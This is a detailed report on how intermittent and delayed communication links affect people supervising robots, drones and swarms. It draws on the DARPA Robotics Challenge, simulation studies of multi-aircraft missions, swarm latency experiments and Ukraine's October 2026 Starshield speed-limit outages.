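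To apply this rule, the machine needs an accurate estimate of its chance of success. If it misclassifies an unfamiliar scene as familiar, it may act on an estimate of 80% when the true figure is closer to 8%. An operator with a working link might spot the error, but during an outage the only human check is the limits people set beforehand, such as where the machine may go and which actions it may take.

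## What happens to the operator's grasp of events during an outage?

During link loss, the operator has to rely on memory and prediction for situation awareness, which is the grasp of what is happening around the vehicle and what will happen next. The last picture stays on the screen and gets older, and nobody knows when the next one will arrive. With a steady 3 s delay, the operator sees everything late but still knows how old each picture is and when to expect the next one.

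As with a predictive display, other people's movements are the hardest to predict. Suppose the last picture shows a truck driving at 10 m/s. After 10 s, it could be anywhere within 100 m, an area of about 0.03 km². After 2 minutes, it could be anywhere within 1.2 km, an area of about 4.5 km², so an outage 12 times as long makes the area to search 144 times as large.

### How long a decision waits

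Suppose a link works for 60 s at a time and then fails for 120 s on average, and a vehicle requests a decision from its operator at a random moment. The link is working a third of the time, so a third of requests get through at once. The rest wait for the outage to end.

If every outage lasts exactly 120 s, requests that arrive during an outage come halfway through it on average and so wait an average of 60 s. The average wait for all requests is therefore 2/3 × 60 = 40 s, plus the operator's thinking time.

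Real outages vary in length. If their lengths are exponentially distributed, the link is equally likely to return in the next second however long it has been down. The expected time remaining is then always 120 s, and the average wait is 2/3 × 120 = 80 s. In general,

average wait = average of (outage length)² / (2 × average length of a full cycle)

where a full cycle is one working period and one outage, here 180 s. The outage length is squared because a long outage catches more requests and also keeps each of them waiting longer.

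| Outage lengths | Average outage (s) | Average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 120 s | 120 | 40 |
| Exponentially distributed | 120 | 80 |
| Nine of 20 s for every one of 1,020 s | 120 | 290 |

All three links are down two-thirds of the time, so total downtime is a poor guide to how long a decision will be delayed. Planners also need to know how much the outages vary.

The pattern of outages also affects what the operator can infer from how long the link has been down. After 100 s on the first link, contact will return in 20 s. On the second, the operator should still expect to wait another 120 s. On the third, any outage that has lasted more than 20 s will last 1,020 s in total, so the operator should stop waiting and plan for a long outage. A vehicle with a neglect time of 3 minutes would outlast every outage on the first link, but about 22% of those on the second would exceed that time.

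### What the vehicle does in the meantime

Engineers can choose among several lost-link behaviours, and each leaves the operator with something different to predict.

| Behaviour | What the vehicle does | What the operator has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops, hovers or circles | Whether it is safe there, and how long its fuel or battery will last |
| Return | Goes back to a chosen point or to where it last had a signal | How far it has got, and whether its route is clear |
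| Continue | Carries on with its orders | Which orders it has finished, and whether the rest still make sense |
| Land | Comes down immediately or at a chosen site | Where it will come down, and who or what will be there |

A vehicle that holds its position during an outage is easy to find afterwards, but in combat it may also be an easy target. Continuing the task gets the most work done, but it also leaves the operator with the most to figure out once the link returns. Designers can also combine behaviours. For example, a drone might hover for a minute, return if the link is still down, and land early if its battery runs low. The operator then has to know which stage the drone has reached.

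A vehicle usually detects link loss when no message arrives within a set time, so an operator who is wrong about that time will misjudge the vehicle's position. Suppose a drone is 3 km from home and flying away at 15 m/s when its link fails. If it waits 10 s and then turns back at the same speed, it will be 2,250 m from home 70 s after the failure. An operator who thinks the timer is set to 30 s would expect it at 2,850 m, which is 600 m too far out.

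An operator looking at a frozen screen also can't tell whether the whole link has failed or only the half that carries the drone's reports. If only the reports have stopped, the drone is still receiving commands and may not turn back at all. When the drone stops receiving commands but keeps sending reports, the operator sees it on live video suddenly turning round for no obvious reason, though an operator who knows the lost-link plan can recognise what has happened.

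### Intermittent video at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a competition that tested how well people could direct robots while receiving only occasional pictures. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks (Crowe, 2015, *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*).

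The operators worked from garages about a quarter of a mile away. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, an article by IWL, which supplied the equipment for restricting the links, gives the rules. Outside the mock building, the robot could send about 300 Mbit/s of video and 3D scans. During the four indoor tasks, from the valve to the rubble, this fast link worked only in one-second bursts separated by blackouts of up to 30 s. The blackouts got shorter during the run and stopped after 45 minutes. Teams did not know the schedule in advance.

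Under the rules, a second link stayed on throughout the blackouts and carried commands and short reports at up to 9,600 bits a second. Operators could still send commands and receive the positions of the robot's joints, so the blackouts were not link loss in the strict sense. At this rate, a report of 30 joint angles at 16 bits each would take only 0.05 s to send, but the compressed colour image described earlier would take 38 s, longer than any of the planned blackouts.

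By the formula above, the average wait for a new picture was at most 14.5 s, even if every blackout lasted the full 30 s. These blackouts were a harder test of prediction than DARPA's trials in December 2013, which *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) describes. The link in those trials never went down completely, and operators could plan around its changes because it alternated every minute between 1 Mbit/s with a 50 ms one-way delay and 100 kbit/s with a 500 ms one-way delay.

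### How teams worked between pictures

Teams in the finals first had to avoid wasting the one-second bursts. According to IWL, some compressed a complete set of images and 3D data until it took a third of a second to send, then sent it three times a second so that at least one copy would get through. Others sent small test messages until one arrived, then used the slow link to tell the robot to start sending. This worked only if they kept the slow link clear of other traffic.

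Operators also needed to know how the robot had moved since the last picture. Boston Engineering, which led an evaluation of the finals for DARPA, describes a "ghost" display that several teams used. It showed the robot twice in a 3D model of the scene, once as it was when the last picture arrived and once in its current pose. The software calculated the current pose from the joint angles arriving over the slow link. One team, IHMC, also placed a virtual valve in the model, which let its operator direct the robot's hand towards the valve without waiting for new video.

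This predictive display depends on live reports of the robot's pose, which would stop in a total outage. It also depends on the valve staying still.

Operators sometimes lost track of events even when the slow link was working. Boston Engineering's evaluators saw robots make the motions of gripping and turning a valve while the hand was beside it, because the 3D scan was old and the software had not tracked the robot's movement accurately enough. One team's display still showed a virtual valve after the team had moved on to other tasks. The operators knew the course well enough to ignore it, but it could have misled them at an unfamiliar disaster site.

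Some teams waited for each burst of data, which slowed them down considerably. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) found that, among highly trained teams, those that simulated a movement before the robot carried it out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks, though other differences between the teams may explain part of the gap. Teams that combined several kinds of sensor data in one adjustable view also performed better.

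The sources disagree about whether autonomy helped. IWL's staff noticed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data, and inferred that they were more autonomous. Boston Engineering compared teams' data use and control methods with their results and found little correlation between autonomy and performance. Its evidence is better, because a team with a good ghost display could also need little data. However, differences in balance may have hidden some benefit from autonomy. Robots that could stand without actively balancing failed about 2% of their attempts at the door, compared with 20% for the others.

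### Which errors were human

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected teams' own accounts of their mistakes. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Software bugs and hardware faults also caused failures, but Atkeson and colleagues came to see operator error as the biggest threat to the robots' performance.

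It isn't clear how many of these errors the blackouts caused. Atkeson and colleagues mainly blame the rush to finish. One of the best-documented errors happened during an outdoor task, while the video link was good. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), by a German team that completed seven of the eight tasks, describes how an operator's mistake ended the team's second attempt to get the robot out of the car. Reaching for a valve that isn't there is a more convincing example of an error caused by an old picture.

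Operators also intervened when robots made errors. NimbRo's robot was badly aligned when it cut the wall, and its automatic movement left some of the marked area in place. An operator noticed during the cut and moved the arm manually to break out the rest. Atkeson and colleagues' team programmed its robot to freeze when it detected that it was pushing itself off balance, which gave the remote operator time to step in. Of the teams using that model of robot, theirs was the only one whose robot didn't fall in the finals.

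### When the links failed by accident

The accidental outages at the finals are closer to real link loss than the planned blackouts. On the second day, Atkeson and colleagues lost contact with their robot for at least six minutes while it was standing in front of the stairs, where it should have had full communications. They had programmed no lost-link behaviour, so the robot stood still and lost a tenth of its allotted hour. They believe that another team's robot, CHIMP, lost contact while driving and crashed the car, and that it could easily have stopped by itself or driven the whole course without help.

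Standing still was a tolerable default for the first robot, but the second was in a moving car and needed a command to brake. Both teams had prepared for blackouts that followed a published pattern, but each met a fault that did not fit it. IWL reports another long interruption, in which a faulty backup power supply took down the network for about 20 minutes. The longest planned blackout was 30 s, so an operator who relied on the rules would have badly underestimated how long an accidental outage could last.

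A later DARPA competition, the Subterranean Challenge, sent teams of robots underground with one human supervisor for each team. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), by a Czech-Canadian group, describes a brief power cut in which the operator lost half of the displays and contact with most of the robots. The robots and their network were unaffected because they ran mainly on batteries. A lost-link plan that considers only the vehicle can easily miss a fault like this at the operator's end.

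Operators still made mistakes with more autonomous robots. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator errors were a significant share of the team's mistakes in its first two events, and attributes them to pressure, the number of robots and computers, and too little practice in unfamiliar places.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared 16 search-and-rescue missions with and without an operator's help. Robots failed in both conditions, and some failures needed a person to fix them. In one mission where the operator could only watch, a tracked robot got too close to some netting and may have begun to pull it into its tracks before a safety operator stopped the robot. In another, the operator felt they could have given only general directions, and the robots "got there anyway". These operators could still see what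 was happening, so the missions tested loss of control without loss of information.

### Catching up when contact returns

When a link returns, the operator first has to find out what has changed. The most relevant experiments interrupted the operator rather than the link. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues had nine students supervise four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, each student had to go to another room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map.

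One group of students returned to the ordinary display, which included a list of past messages. A second group also had a timeline with an icon for each event, and could click an icon to see the map as it was at that moment. A third group could also play back events at about ten times normal speed.

Students with either replay aid noticed 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. Students with an aid did not recover significantly faster, but the groups averaged only three people, too few to rule out a useful difference. Scott and colleagues describe an improvement in the accuracy of simple decisions as significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is just above their lenient threshold of 0.1.

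The aids did not make complex decisions more accurate. In one such decision, a dangerous area had appeared on a drone's route and was moving south. It was better to send the drone round the north side, but to see this, students had to work out how the area had been moving. A student who saw only its current position might choose either side. Students found the timeline cluttered, and the playback seemed to slow them down when the situation was complex.

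*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) later described the replay tool as beneficial, particularly when people had missed complex changes. The 2006 results support that only as a trend. A 2014 experiment by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, in which a team carried out a simulated drone mission under a commander, provides stronger support. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that an aid helped people recover faster and more accurately.

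None of these experiments cut the link to the drones, so the computer had a complete record of events to show the students as soon as they returned. In an outage, the vehicle has to store that record and send it once the link is restored. Twenty events of 100 bytes each would take 1.7 s to send at 9,600 bits a second. Two minutes of video recorded at 2 Mbit/s would take another two minutes over a 2 Mbit/s link, twice the 60 s working period in the earlier example. A short list of events is therefore even more useful after an outage than after an interruption.

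An outage may be easier in one respect, because an operator who has lost contact can use the time to plan, while the students were busy with another task and could not think about the drones. But the operator may not use the time that way. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles on long missions with little to do, and found that they were distracted most of the time. Their performance didn't necessarily suffer, but those who paid more attention did better.

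Catching up also delays decisions. Suppose the operator in the earlier example needs 20 s after each outage before making any decisions. The average wait rises from 40 s to about 54 s if every outage lasts 120 s, and from 80 s to about 94 s if outage lengths are exponentially distributed. The time available for decisions in each cycle falls from 60 s to 40 s.

### The cost of returning to manual control

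Sometimes the operator returns to find that the machine has failed and needs manual control. Kaber, Endsley and colleagues found that higher automation of remotely controlled robots improved performance in normal running but made operators slower to recover when the automation failed. An operator who has been supervising rather than steering must work out what the robot was trying to do and how it was responding before taking over.

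Their experiment tested automation failures, not link failures. An outage could make recovery from an automation failure harder, because the operator may not learn of it until contact returns and will not have seen what led to it. This difficulty does not justify giving the vehicle less autonomy, because nobody can steer it during an outage.

Even with a working link, whether automation saves time depends on how often it fails. If it saves 10 s on every task but adds 60 s to the recovery from each failure, it saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than one task in six. With an intermittent link, a slow recovery can add much more than 60 s. If the link works for 60 s at a time and the operator needs 40 s to understand the failure and take control, only 20 s remain for the repair. A 30 s repair would be interrupted, and after a two-minute outage the operator would have to start catching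 up again. It may be better to use the first seconds of contact to put the robot in a safe state, and then to send instructions for a repair that it can complete by itself.

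## What happens when one person supervises many vehicles over a poor network?

One person can supervise several vehicles if each needs attention only now and then, as mosaic warfare assumes. If the vehicles also have to share reports and divide up the work, a poor network slows their cooperation as well as the operator's decisions. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) studied the combined effect in a simulation of four aircraft and a ground station.

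### One operator and four aircraft

In each 10-minute mission, the aircraft searched for 10 moving targets. When they found one, the operator looked at its picture and labelled it friendly, hostile or unknown. The aircraft then had to keep track of hostile and unknown targets by returning to each one before it moved too far to find again. An armed aircraft could attack a hostile target only while another aircraft was tracking it, and only after the operator had confirmed the launch.

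Software at the ground station proposed a list of tasks, the operator approved or changed it, and the aircraft divided the tasks among themselves. The operator did not steer or give orders to individual aircraft. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a version of the same system in which each aircraft bids for a task according to how much it would add to the value of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. In their experiment with real operators, human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but did not significantly improve it on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

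Cummings and colleagues point out that the aircraft can carry out their plans even if the link to the ground station fails. But they could not continue the whole mission for long, because in the system Southern describes, the operator has to identify each new target, approve each return visit and confirm each attack. Without the operator, the aircraft would finish their approved tasks, lose track of the targets one after another and go back to searching. Also, unless every aircraft can still exchange messages with every other, directly or through relays, the auction is not guaranteed to prevent two aircraft from taking the same task.

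Southern used a statistical model as the operator, because running thousands of missions with people would have been impractical. He based it on records of 30 people who had used the system over a good network. For each decision, the model drew a response time at random from a distribution fitted to theirs. It took 6.8 s on average to identify a target, 4.0 s to confirm a weapon launch and 5.2 s to review a plan. It identified every target correctly, approved every launch and tried to change 32% of the plans it reviewed.

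### Three networks and 3,780 missions

Southern compared three network layouts. In the fully connected network, the ground station and the four aircraft could all send messages directly to one another. In the "groups" network, the aircraft formed two pairs. Each aircraft had a direct link to its partner and to the ground station, which relayed messages between the pairs. In the "round-robin" network, messages could travel only one way round a ring.

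| Network | One-way links | Most links a message must cross | Round trip between ground and aircraft at 10 s per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | 1 | 20 s |
| Two pairs | 12 | 2 | 20 s |
| Ring | 5 | 4 | 50 s |

A message took 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 s to cross each link. The software prompted the operator to review the plan at one of seven intervals, from 30 to 120 s. Southern ran 30 missions for each of the 126 combinations, or 3,780 missions, using 26 days of computing time spread over seven computers.

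Every message arrived and the delay on each link stayed constant, so the study tested the effects of delay and missing links, but not of jitter or link loss. The ring would be especially vulnerable to link loss, because the failure of any one of its five links would leave some members unable to reach others.

### Searching suffered less than tracking and attacking

The table gives the averages for each network from the thesis's appendix, across all delays and replanning intervals.

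| Measure | Fully connected | Two pairs | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Targets found | 54.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Time targets were tracked | 92.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 28.1% | 27.3% | 19.5% |

The network layout had almost no effect on searching, and delay had only a small effect. A delay of 4 s per link reduced the area searched by 3.2 percentage points and the targets found by 3.3 points. At 10 s, the reductions were 4.3 and 3.0 points, not significantly different from those at 4 s.

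Delay did little harm to searching because each aircraft could plan its own path. Prompt messages helped nearby aircraft avoid searching the same ground, but this benefit was small, and once it was lost, further delay had little effect. Southern also suggests that each target found left less time to search, because the aircraft then had to track it. Delay may also have left more time for searching, since an aircraft could continue to search while it waited for a delayed task.

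Tracking and attacking both worsened as the delay grew. Increasing the delay from zero to 10 s per link reduced the time targets were tracked by about 4 points in the fully connected and paired networks, but by about 15 points in the ring. (According to one sentence in the thesis, tracking was worse at 4 s than at 10 s, but the accompanying graph and Southern's conclusions show the opposite.) Averaged over the three networks, the share of hostile targets destroyed fell by 9.7 points at 4 s and 17.3 points at 10 s, and it fell fastest in the ring.

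The ground station has to send an approved tracking task to the aircraft, and the aircraft have to agree on who will do it, before the target moves too far. Short delays use up only spare time, but longer ones make the aircraft arrive too late. This could explain why the ring network lost nearly four times as much tracking as the others, although its round trips between ground and aircraft took only two and a half times as long.

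Destroying a target is the task most affected by delay because it takes more steps, and each one can add a delay. With a delay of 10 s per link, news of a target could take 40 s to travel around the ring to the ground station. If the aircraft then lost the target before the attack, the system cancelled the attack until they found it again.

The paired network, with eight fewer links, did about as well as the fully connected one. Southern attributes this to its direct links between the ground station and every aircraft. If he is right, a designer who can include only some of the links should give these priority. But he did not compare networks with the same number of links in different places, so he could not measure how much any particular link matters. In the ring, for instance, performance might depend on how soon an order from the ground station reaches the armed aircraft.

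### Why more frequent replanning did not help

Southern found no evidence that operators can make up for old information by updating the plan more often. Prompting the operator every 30 s instead of every 120 s increased target tracking time by 3.1 points, but reduced the area searched by 6.4 points and the targets found by 4.4 points. It had no consistent effect on the number of hostile targets destroyed. More frequent replanning kept the aircraft busier with assigned tasks and left them less time to search. This trade-off did not change significantly with delay or network layout.

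A new plan has to cross the same slow links as the old one. In the ring at 10 s per link, a plan takes 40 s to reach the last aircraft. If the operator approves a new plan every 30 s, the ground station sends each new plan before the last aircraft has received the previous one. The reports used to make each plan can also be up to 40 s old.

However, the 30 s interval was difficult to test fairly with this model. In the earlier experiment, people prompted every 30 s had often missed messages telling them that unknown targets were friendly or hostile. Southern therefore made the simulated operator act on only 40% of these messages at the 30 s interval, compared with 70% at longer intervals. A person with better message alerts might gain more from frequent replanning.

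Southern's results show only that changing the replanning interval did not compensate for communication delay. They do not support Southern's conclusion that the system shields operators from the effects of communication failures, because the simulated operator could not change its behaviour in response to delay.

### What two confirmations cost

A simplified example shows how delays add up before an attack. Suppose an aircraft sends a picture of a new target to the operator, who identifies it and replies. When the armed aircraft is in position, it sends a second picture, and the operator confirms the launch. Both requests and both replies cross one link, with a delay of 10 s each:

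10 + 6.8 + 10 + 10 + 4.0 + 10 = 50.8 s

The two decisions would take about 11 s without the network delay, but they take about 51 s with it, or 8.5% of a 10-minute mission. In the ring, each request and its reply together cross all five links, so the total rises to about 111 s. The 51 s and 111 s totals exclude reviewing the plan, sharing out the task and flying to the target.

These are averages, and some decisions take much longer. Under the distribution that Southern fitted, about 3% of identifications take more than 20 s.

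The delay also makes the confirmation less reliable. Over one 10 s link in each direction, the operator's approval reaches the armed aircraft 24 s after it took the picture. In that time, someone walking at 1.5 m/s could cover 36 m and enter the area of the attack. In the ring, the picture would be 54 s old, long enough to walk 81 m. The aircraft may still have the target in view, but the operator approved an attack on the earlier scene. To prevent this, the system could give each approval an expiry time. The aircraft could also cancel the launch if anyone new appears, but this would depend on its ability to recognise people.

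### When several vehicles need help at once

Steady delay does not necessarily give an operator more work. The operator can answer one aircraft while a message from another is on its way. An intermittent link is harder to manage because requests pile up during each outage.

Suppose each of four aircraft needs one decision a minute, and each decision takes 6.8 s. With a working link, the operator is busy for 27 s of every minute. Now suppose the link works for 60 s and then fails for 120 s, as in the earlier example. The aircraft need 12 decisions in each three-minute cycle, which take 82 s, but the operator has only 60 s of contact, so the backlog grows with every cycle.

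At this rate of requests, one person could keep up with at most eight aircraft over a perfect link but only two over the intermittent one. The calculation assumes that the operator can work only while the link is up. If the aircraft sent all their pictures in the first few seconds of contact, the operator could keep working through them during the outage. The aircraft would not get the answers until the next contact, so this would work better for decisions that stay valid for several minutes, such as labelling a building, than for approving an attack on a moving vehicle.

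Aircraft that handle routine decisions themselves would send fewer requests. If each one needed help every four minutes instead of every minute, one person could supervise at most 11 aircraft over the intermittent link, up from two. The number of vehicles one person can supervise therefore depends on how often they need help, how much of the time the link works, and how fast the person is.

### What a simulated operator cannot show

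Southern checked his model against the earlier experiment with people. With no delay and a fully connected network, the model and the people did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found or hostile targets destroyed, at any of the three replanning intervals he compared. He did not report the same check for tracking, one of the two measures that poor communication worsened most.

The thesis also gives differing figures for destroyed targets and does not explain why. The averages lie between 50% and 75% in the comparison with people, but stay below 40% in the main results, even without delay. The comparison may count only the hostile targets that the aircraft had found, while the main results count all of them. If so, with a little over half of the targets found, the two sets of figures would roughly agree.

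More seriously, the check covered only good communication. Southern acknowledges that the model would miss any change in people's behaviour under long delays, and recommends testing this with real operators. Running the model 3,780 times gives precise averages for one kind of operator but does not show how people would differ.

A real operator might react to delay in ways that the simulated operator never did. They might get confused when a target's symbol on the map is 40 s out of date, or send an order twice because the first seems to have had no effect. They might stop trusting the software's plans and start changing more of them. Some might adapt well, for example by giving the most urgent work to the aircraft nearest the ground station. Southern had also based the simulated operator's replanning times only on people who replanned when prompted, leaving out those who largely ignored the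 prompts and worked to their own schedule.

These omissions could make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. The simulation is good evidence of how delay slowed that mission's system of deadlines, relays and approvals, but weak evidence of how well a person would have run the mission.

### Guiding a swarm with a 20-second delay

Experiments with people confirm that delay can change an operator's strategy. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues asked 21 people to guide a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a field 100 m square. A swarm is a group of simple robots that coordinate mainly with their neighbours. The participants had to find coloured targets, and a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once.

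The participants could tell the whole swarm to stop or to move in a chosen direction. Each robot started with a random error in its direction, which it corrected every 2 s by averaging its own direction with its neighbours'. A third command made the robots move apart if they were closer than 1.5 m and together if more than 3 m apart.

Each person did the task with no delay, with a delay of 10 s in each direction, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. The display drew a lighter shadow where each robot would be if it kept its current speed and direction.

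| Measure | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Direction commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay reduced the number of targets found by 16% and the coverage of target-rich areas by a third. The predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. Walker and colleagues conclude that it removed the harm from delay, because the remaining differences from the undelayed condition were not statistically significant. In an experiment with 21 people, however, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Walker and colleagues also report no direct test of whether people working under delay did better with the display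 than without it.

The robots' low speed and the open field made prediction easy. At 0.5 m/s, the robots travelled only 10 m during the 20 s round trip. The display's main weakness was that it predicted each robot would continue straight ahead, but the robots kept turning to match their neighbours.

### When it helps to leave a swarm alone

With delay, people gave 36% fewer direction commands, which resembles the move-and-wait strategy of people controlling a single robot arm. As a side benefit, the swarm's connectivity was about a third higher than without delay. This measure is zero when the swarm has split and rises as robots have more neighbours in range.

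Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm may do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. Every new direction command brings back the robots' random errors, and the robots need time to agree on a direction again. An operator who keeps correcting the swarm may therefore prevent it from settling.

A swarm can benefit from being left alone, but its neglect tolerance is still limited. Suppose its robots need eight rounds of averaging, or 16 s, to agree on a direction. An operator who must wait 20 s to see the result of a command loses little by waiting. But if the link then fails for two minutes, the swarm travels 60 m, which could take it past the targets or out of the field.

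The evidence for neglect benevolence is indirect, because the experimenters did not assign people different waiting times. The delayed swarms were better connected but still found fewer targets, so the better connection did not make up for the harm caused by the delay. A direct test would have people wait for different lengths of time, with no communication delay, and compare how many targets they found.

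People who often told the robots to space themselves out kept the swarm better connected and covered more ground, but the robots had less chance to agree on a direction and strayed further from the one people wanted. These people found about as many targets as those who seldom gave the command. Even with the delay, people sent most of their spacing commands without waiting to see the result of the last direction command.

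*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests that software could use the time since the last command, the accuracy of the swarm's heading and how well the swarm is holding together to estimate when it is ready for a new command. Over a slow link, the robots could make this estimate on board and hold a new command until they are ready, though they should act on an urgent stop order at once.

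### How few recent experiments involve people

A search of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found only two human-subject studies since 2020 in which a person worked with several robots over a deliberately degraded link. Neither repeats Southern's mission with a real operator. Journals and military laboratories may hold other such studies.

*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) reports a study in which 20 students directed nine simulated robots to push objects to a goal. The time between screen updates ranged from almost nothing to 2.5 s. People took significantly longer to finish once the gap reached 1 s. They gave about as many commands as before but waited longer between them. Two people stopped early at the longest gaps, and 11 others reached the limit of their frustration at 2.5 s but carried on. The other seven thought they could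 have coped with even longer gaps. A model of the average operator would miss these differences in tolerance.

Patel and colleagues then put the students in pairs and gave each person a screen that updated every 0.25 s or 2.25 s. Pairs took longest when both screens were slow. When only one person had a slow screen, that person rated the system as less competent, predictable and reliable than their partner did, although both were directing the same robots. Two supervisors who share a group of vehicles could therefore disagree about whether to trust the system simply because one has a worse link.

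In the other study, *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024), each of 22 people searched a room for imaginary gas leaks with the help of two wheeled robots, which experimenters secretly drove. For half of the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for help for three minutes but continued their own inspections. One message warned of a possible communications problem, and another announced when it was over. Afterwards, these participants trusted the robots significantly less than those who had no outage.

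The participants worked in the same room as the robots, so the study does not show how a distant supervisor would react. Some loss of trust was reasonable because the robots had been unavailable, but an explanation and a restored link did not prevent it. An operator who trusts the vehicles less after an outage might check them more often, which would add to the backlog just when several vehicles need decisions.

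Other recent experiments cover only part of the problem. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied remote supervision of a single simulated robot. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of people control a drone and a ground robot but did not vary link quality. It notes that in critical missions each robot typically has its own operator or team.

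People who supervise large groups of robots may divide the work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five large field experiments with swarms of low-cost air and ground vehicles, run under a DARPA programme. The team split the human work into five roles, including a commander who set the mission's goals, an operator who reported on the situation and gave tactical advice, and an engineer responsible for the swarm's health. Southern's study had a single operator, so it offers little evidence about whether a team like this would cope better with a poor network.

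## What has happened when links failed in the field and in combat?

In combat, links often fail without warning and an enemy can exploit the failure, whereas a laboratory experimenter decides when the link fails and can repeat the mission with a good one. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian crews began losing satellite contact with drones in flight. Whether a drone lost contact depended mainly on its speed.

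### A link that failed above a certain speed

Many of Ukraine's longer-range drones carry a satellite terminal that uses Starshield, the military version of Starlink. A Pentagon contract in December 2024 brought the number of terminals in Ukraine with Starshield access to 3,000, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). The terminal carries video to the crew and commands to the drone. Marszałkowski points out in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (2026) that the terminal is not mainly a navigation system, so a drone that loses the link may still be able to navigate.

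Early in 2026, Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to their drones, and SpaceX responded by cutting off terminals that moved faster than 75 km/h, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia’s Starlink Use*. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military users had special accounts without this speed limit. Their terminals could stay connected at nearly 470 km/h.

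That changed at 1:43 a.m. on 14 October, according to a timeline in *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* from UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government. At first, people disagreed about the speed at which contact failed. NV's *Ukrainian troops cancel drone missions after Starlink restrictions* (2026) and Stanciuc's *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (2026) give several of the figures in the table.

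| Speed (km/h) | Who reported it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Drone operators, after later analysis | UNITED24 Media |
| 60–70 | Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who had first said 160 | NV |
| 72–161 | Several units, with different vehicles | Stanciuc |
| 75 | At least three units | Militarnyi |
| 110–120 | 7th Air Assault Corps | NV |
| 161 | Drone operators, from 8:13 p.m. that day | UNITED24 Media |

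Much of the disagreement may come from the delay between a terminal exceeding the speed limit and losing its link. The operators' later analysis found that the limit was 60 km/h until the evening, but that a terminal kept working for two to three minutes after exceeding it. A drone still accelerating after launch could therefore reach 160 km/h before its link failed, and its crew would naturally take 160 km/h to be the limit. That evening, the limit rose to 161 km/h (100 mph).

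The lag does not explain everything. The 7th Air Assault Corps described interruptions of only 10 to 20 s, but a strict speed limit should keep the link down until the drone slows, so some of these dropouts may have had another cause. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that SpaceX fixed separate connection outages while the speed limit stayed in place.

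### What the crews lost

The corps's drones had enough on-board autonomy to keep flying during the interruptions, but they were harder to control. At 110–120 km/h, a drone travels about 300 to 670 m in 10 to 20 s. An autopilot can hold a course over that distance, but the crew could miss a turning or a target. Crews still needed the video to find targets and decide what to attack.

Unlike a pilot facing jamming or a blocked signal, a crew could restore contact by slowing the drone. But slower drones are easier to shoot down, and some strike drones need a high speed to launch. A 50 km flight takes 15 minutes at 200 km/h and 50 minutes at 60 km/h, so obeying the original limit would expose the drone to enemy fire for more than three times as long. One unit in the corps's area cancelled some of its missions on the first day.

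Another unit stopped its strikes with a drone called the Hornet, and the unit's commander said that "all operations are on hold". Some of these strikes had used one drone with a satellite terminal to relay signals by radio to the others, which let them reach targets beyond Russian jamming. This requires fewer terminals, but if the relay loses its link, the crew loses contact with every drone that depends on it.

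Some crews lost drones when Starshield was disrupted. In NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, a commander named Oleh says his drones were heading for Russian targets when their video stopped. Other commanders reported losing drones, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that the number of successful strikes fell significantly that day, especially against supply routes and vehicles. None of these accounts includes a count, so they cannot show what share of flights failed.

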